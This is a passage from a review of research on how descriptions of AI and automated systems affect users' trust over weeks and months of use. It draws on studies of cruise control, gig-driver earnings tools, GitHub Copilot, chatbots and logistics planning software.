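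The main weakness of the long studies is their small samples. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi et al. followed 15 drivers in a simulator for ten days with a cruise control that was fully reliable, reliable half the time or never reliable. Trust in the fully reliable system rose over time, but drivers' trust did not match the system's actual reliability. If the drivers were divided equally, each condition had five, and a comparison of two such groups would usually detect only a difference of about two standard deviations. That might be enough to distinguish trust in a working system from trust in a useless one, but the comparison would be far too insensitive to detect what remained of a framing effect.

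### The missing experiment with language models

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different descriptions of a language model and measured their trust again days later. The model-tier experiment by Morabito and colleagues used descriptions of this kind but took place in one session. The 18-day study of financial predictions lasted long enough, but it compared a human adviser with an algorithm.

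Such an experiment would not need to be very large if the initial effect were strong. In the model-tier experiment, the gap in intelligence ratings before use was 0.66 standard deviations. If half of that gap remained after a week, researchers would need about 145 people in each group to detect it reliably, or 180 if a fifth of them dropped out. Keeping the system the same would be harder. A provider may change its model during the study, and participants may use the same model under its real name at work, where they would read the claims the experiment was trying to control. Researchers could avoid the first problem by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. They could address the second only by asking participants what else they had used and heard.

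## Field studies and surveys of trust over months of use

People who use AI systems in everyday life can lose money or an evening's work when the system makes a mistake, and they learn of the mistake from their earnings or from a program that doesn't run. Field studies can also follow these users for months. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, which cannot show whether an effect persists.

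Field studies almost never assign people different descriptions of the same system, and without such groups, we can learn little about framing from changes in average trust. Suppose a firm tells half its clerks that its invoice program is excellent and the other half that it is poor, and the two groups' trust starts at 80 and 50. If the overall average rises from 65 to 70 over six months, both groups may be at 70, which would mean the framing effect has disappeared, or they may be at 85 and 55, which would mean the gap hasn't changed.

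### Gig drivers and their expected earnings

One field study, *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), did compare groups. Its participants were 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool recommended which hours each driver should work and estimated the earnings. Drivers used it on seven days within two weeks and could ignore its advice.

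The tool calculated its estimates the same way for everyone but presented them in four ways. One group saw average earnings for the week, and a second saw averages for each day. A third saw the weekly average with a range from a bad week to a good one. The fourth saw the same range worded more cautiously, as what a driver following the schedule would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

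| Estimate shown | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Daily trust | Trust after day 7 | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Weekly average with range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

The last three columns give fitted values for drivers who earned less than the estimate, so the figures can be compared down each column but not across the rows.

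The two groups with ranges provide the best test of framing, because they saw the same kinds of figures and only the wording differed. Before use, the cautious wording lowered trust by 0.82 points (p = 0.037). In the daily ratings, the gap was 0.75 points (p = 0.018), and the best-fitting model included no change in the gap over time. After the seventh day, the gap was 0.31 points and no longer significant.

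That last figure is too imprecise to show that the effect of the wording wore off. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.0, so the gap could have disappeared or stayed as large as it was at the start. The final questionnaire also used different questions, and only 33 of the 51 drivers were left to answer it. There is slightly better evidence that the range itself lost its advantage over the plain weekly average. That advantage fell from 0.84 points before use to 0.36 in the daily ratings and −0.07 at the end, but the final estimate is just as imprecise.

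Drivers who saw daily averages or the cautious wording reported the least trust in the daily ratings but were the most likely to keep using the tool. However, Chen and colleagues counted drivers as no longer relying on it if they asked to use it less, paused it or failed to complete the next day's survey. A driver who liked the tool but was tired of surveys would count as having stopped. More drivers dropped out of the other two groups, which probably explains much of the difference in measured reliance.

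Drivers also trusted the tool more, and were more likely to keep relying on it, on days when they felt they had earned at least what it predicted. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow it afterwards. In the survey, drivers whose first day met the estimate gave final trust ratings about half a point higher, which is consistent with this but inconclusive (p = 0.13).

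All four versions were truthful, and drivers saw their version each time they used the tool. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a false claim that people hear once.

### Students, chatbot users and logistics experts

Studies that don't compare framings can still show whether people's trust changes during use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students in California as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The study began with an 80-minute lecture in which the instructor explained how such systems work, demonstrated correct and incorrect output, and gave the students a short task. The students then had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

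After the lecture, 49.3% of the students said that their trust had increased and 16.9% that it had decreased. After the project, 39.4% said that their trust had increased since the project began and 36.6% that it had decreased. A decrease during the project does not mean that trust had fallen below its level before the lecture. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly throughout, from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale.

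The lecture partly described the system, and students tested that description during the project. If the lecture had raised expectations too high, the students who gained trust from it should have been especially likely to lose trust during the project. There is little sign of this. Of the 35 who gained trust from the lecture, 14 (40%) then lost some and 17 gained more. Of the other 36, 12 (33%) lost some. But everyone attended the same lecture, so Shah and colleagues could not compare its effect with that of a more or less favourable one.

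The students' reasons suggest that they paid attention to how well Copilot performed. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Some students whose trust did not change said that Copilot had performed as they expected. Trust rose for some students and fell for others even though they all worked on the same assignment, and an average would not show these opposite changes.

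Ratings of a chatbot that gave advice about relationships rose with use, although such advice is harder to judge than code, which users can quickly test by running it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third drew on a survey the user had completed before the study. Perceived competence rose by about 0.14 points per session in every condition, and ratings of usefulness rose at the same rate.

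Part of the rise may come from familiarity, or from users learning to ask better questions. Participants had little independent evidence that the chatbot's advice was good, and their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change. The study also had no group that answered the questionnaires without using a chatbot, so the rise could partly come from answering the same questions five times.

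After the experiment's first session, people with either personalised version reported being less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary one. For the survey-based version, the fitted gap shrank from 0.39 points in the first session to about 0.19 in the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues tested this narrowing directly (p = 0.046), but this was one of many exploratory tests. They detected no narrowing for the version with summaries. Participants did not learn which version they had until the end, so these gaps came from how the chatbots behaved, and the result is only an analogy for the effect of a description.

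*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university, conducted over six months, about AI, mostly ChatGPT. Average ratings of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 8, then slipped to 4.9. Confidence that it kept data safe fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9, so a single trust score could have hidden both changes.

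The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people joined or left between surveys. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. If occasional users trusted AI less and stopped answering, average perceived reliability would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the first and last surveys are treated as separate samples, the rise in perceived reliability is about twice its standard error, so it is uncertain whether perceived reliability changed at all.

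Regular use did not guarantee good feedback either. The surveys included mathematical problems, and on the hardest one 48% of answers were right, while belief that the answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. People who never learn that an answer they accepted was wrong will remember it as a success.

Professionals may learn a system's faults better when they use it for years. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts pointed out its flaws clearly but had come to trust it over time. They also overrode decisions they knew to be correct when following them would have harmed their colleagues' well-being, so measuring only how often they followed the system would have underestimated their trust.

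Beliefs from before first use can also resurface later. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance, talked to a new generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they viewed it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Repeated use seems to have brought people closer to what they already believed about such systems. They may have been applying earlier expectations, or getting to know both chatbots in their usual way.

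Fer and colleagues also found that initial trust strongly predicted later trust, in a visual search experiment with five sessions two days apart. Their best model explained 70% of the variation in later trust when it included initial trust, and 52% when it did not. This may simply reflect participants' general disposition to trust.

### False beliefs about cruise control

Studies of adaptive cruise control help explain why some false beliefs may survive months of use. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers with no experience of the system read the owner's manual, then drove the same route on real roads ten times within two months. Their trust rose, levelled off after the fifth drive (185 km, or three and a half hours of driving), and did not fall afterwards.

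The rise followed a power law, a curve on which each doubling of experience brings a similar proportional change, so early drives matter much more than later ones. The gap between groups in the Beta-Bernoulli model has nearly this shape once the number of cases is well above the prior weight, whereas the gap under the delta rule does not. But data from 15 drivers can hardly settle which rule people follow, and all 15 had the same accurate description.

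The drivers' knowledge of the system kept changing after their trust had stabilised. Limitations described in the manual tended to drop out of their mental models if they never encountered them, as the false warnings had in Beggiato and Krems's simulator study. Drivers cannot tell from uneventful driving whether a warning is false or merely concerns something rare.

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) studied 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, testing their knowledge of the system six times over six months. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety sponsored the study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*.

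| Measure | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Knowledge of its limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Overall knowledge | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence in own answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Overall knowledge and knowledge of limitations may also have improved, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.08 and 0.07). Two of the questions were whether the system reacts to stationary objects such as traffic cones and whether it correctly detects motorcycles that are not in the middle of the lane. For a typical system, the answer to both is no.

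An owner can drive for months without meeting either situation. Suppose a limitation matters on one drive in a hundred. After 100 drives, 37% of owners will not have encountered it. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, only relevant cases weaken the influence of a description, and these owners have had none. Their many successful drives are good evidence that the system can follow an ordinary car, but if they generalise from those drives to motorcycles, they will grow more confident in a belief they have never tested.

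At the end of the six months, 12 of the 37 owners were confident despite weak knowledge. They averaged 67% on the test and 90% for confidence. Their test scores had fallen slightly over that time, while those of the owners with strong final knowledge had risen. This contrast is less informative because Carney and colleagues grouped owners by their final scores, so anyone who happened to do badly on the last test would land in a weak-knowledge group and appear to have got worse. The owners also had different cars, so an answer that was wrong for a typical system might have been right for their own.

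Drivers in an earlier study who had received a short but extensive introduction to the system knew more about it than owners did after six months of use. In a simulator, they also reacted faster when the cruise control failed to detect a slow motorcycle. Neither study measured how trust changed, but a description may be the only information people have about rare situations.

In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023), Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues gave drivers four simulator sessions with a driver-assistance system, about a week apart. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who encountered rare problems as well as routine events understood the system better than those who encountered only routine events.

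### Does the direction depend on the type of AI?

In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Glikson and Woolley argued that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with use, while trust in virtual agents, such as chatbots, and in AI embedded in other software tends to start high and fall.

Most of the later results for chatbots and embedded AI do not fit the review's prediction. Perceived competence rose in the personalisation study, as did perceived reliability in the three university surveys. The logistics experts came to trust their planning system, and the students' average trust in Copilot rose slightly. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, however, students' reliance on a language model tended to start high and fall after errors, as the review would predict.

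Initial trust may explain these differences better than the type of AI does. The clerk who heard that the program was 90% accurate and the clerk who heard 60% used the same program, but their trust moved in opposite directions. The students' initial trust in Copilot and the first reliability ratings at the German university were both near the middle of the scale, so good performance had plenty of room to raise them. Many users of earlier chatbots and algorithms may have expected near-perfection and been disappointed. If so, a description of an AI could determine whether trust rises or falls by setting its starting level.

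The aspect of trust also matters, since confidence in data safety fell while perceived reliability rose.

### Dropout, product changes and repeated descriptions

In the gig-driver study, more than a third of the drivers left before the end, and the proportion varied with the framing. The final ratings therefore compare only the drivers who stayed under each framing. The interviews with logistics experts had a similar limitation, since they could not include anyone who had changed jobs because they disliked the planning system.

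Paying participants can reduce dropout. Akbulut and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and lost fewer than 10% of those who started, with no detectable difference between conditions. But payment can also keep dissatisfied people using the chatbot, so researchers cannot observe when they would have stopped without the money. Researchers could learn more by letting participants stop using the chatbot while still paying them to answer questions about it.

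A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot between two surveys, so a rise in perceived reliability may come from a better model rather than from users learning about the old one. Updates can interfere with that learning too. The logistics experts' trust suffered from the system's inconsistencies and from frequent efforts to improve it, which made it harder for them to understand and control.

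Such changes would be less of a problem in a study that randomly assigned the descriptions. Both groups would get the new version at the same time, so the difference between them would still be informative, even though neither group's average would be. However, people who had heard an unfavorable description might decide that the update had fixed the faults and stop believing the description sooner than they otherwise would have.

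The third obstacle is that users keep hearing new descriptions. Each release comes with a new name and new claims, much like those on the landing pages in the model-tier experiment. In cars, a feature's name can remind drivers of the claim on every drive. In AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect*, Maureen Vogel of the US National Safety Council warns that terms such as "autopilot" could lead drivers to leave too much to the car.

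To see how much repetition could matter, suppose one group always hears favourable descriptions and another unfavourable ones, each description counts as much as 15 cases, and users see 60 cases between releases. The table gives the share of the initial gap between the groups that remains just before the next release.

| Cases seen | One description at the start | New description with each release |
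|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 20% |
| 120 | 11% | 20% |
| 180 | 8% | 20% |
| 600 | 2% | 20% |

When the descriptions are repeated, the gap never falls below 20%, because the descriptions accumulate as fast as the cases do. The result is the same if users treat every release as a new system and start learning from scratch.

A survey that finds a difference in trust between two brands after a year cannot show that first impressions last, because the same difference could arise if the brands' descriptions lost most of their influence within weeks but users kept seeing them. To tell these apart, researchers could give everyone the same system under different names, then switch half of each group to a neutral name after a few months. If the gap in trust shrank only among people who no longer saw the original name, repeated exposure to the name had been sustaining it.
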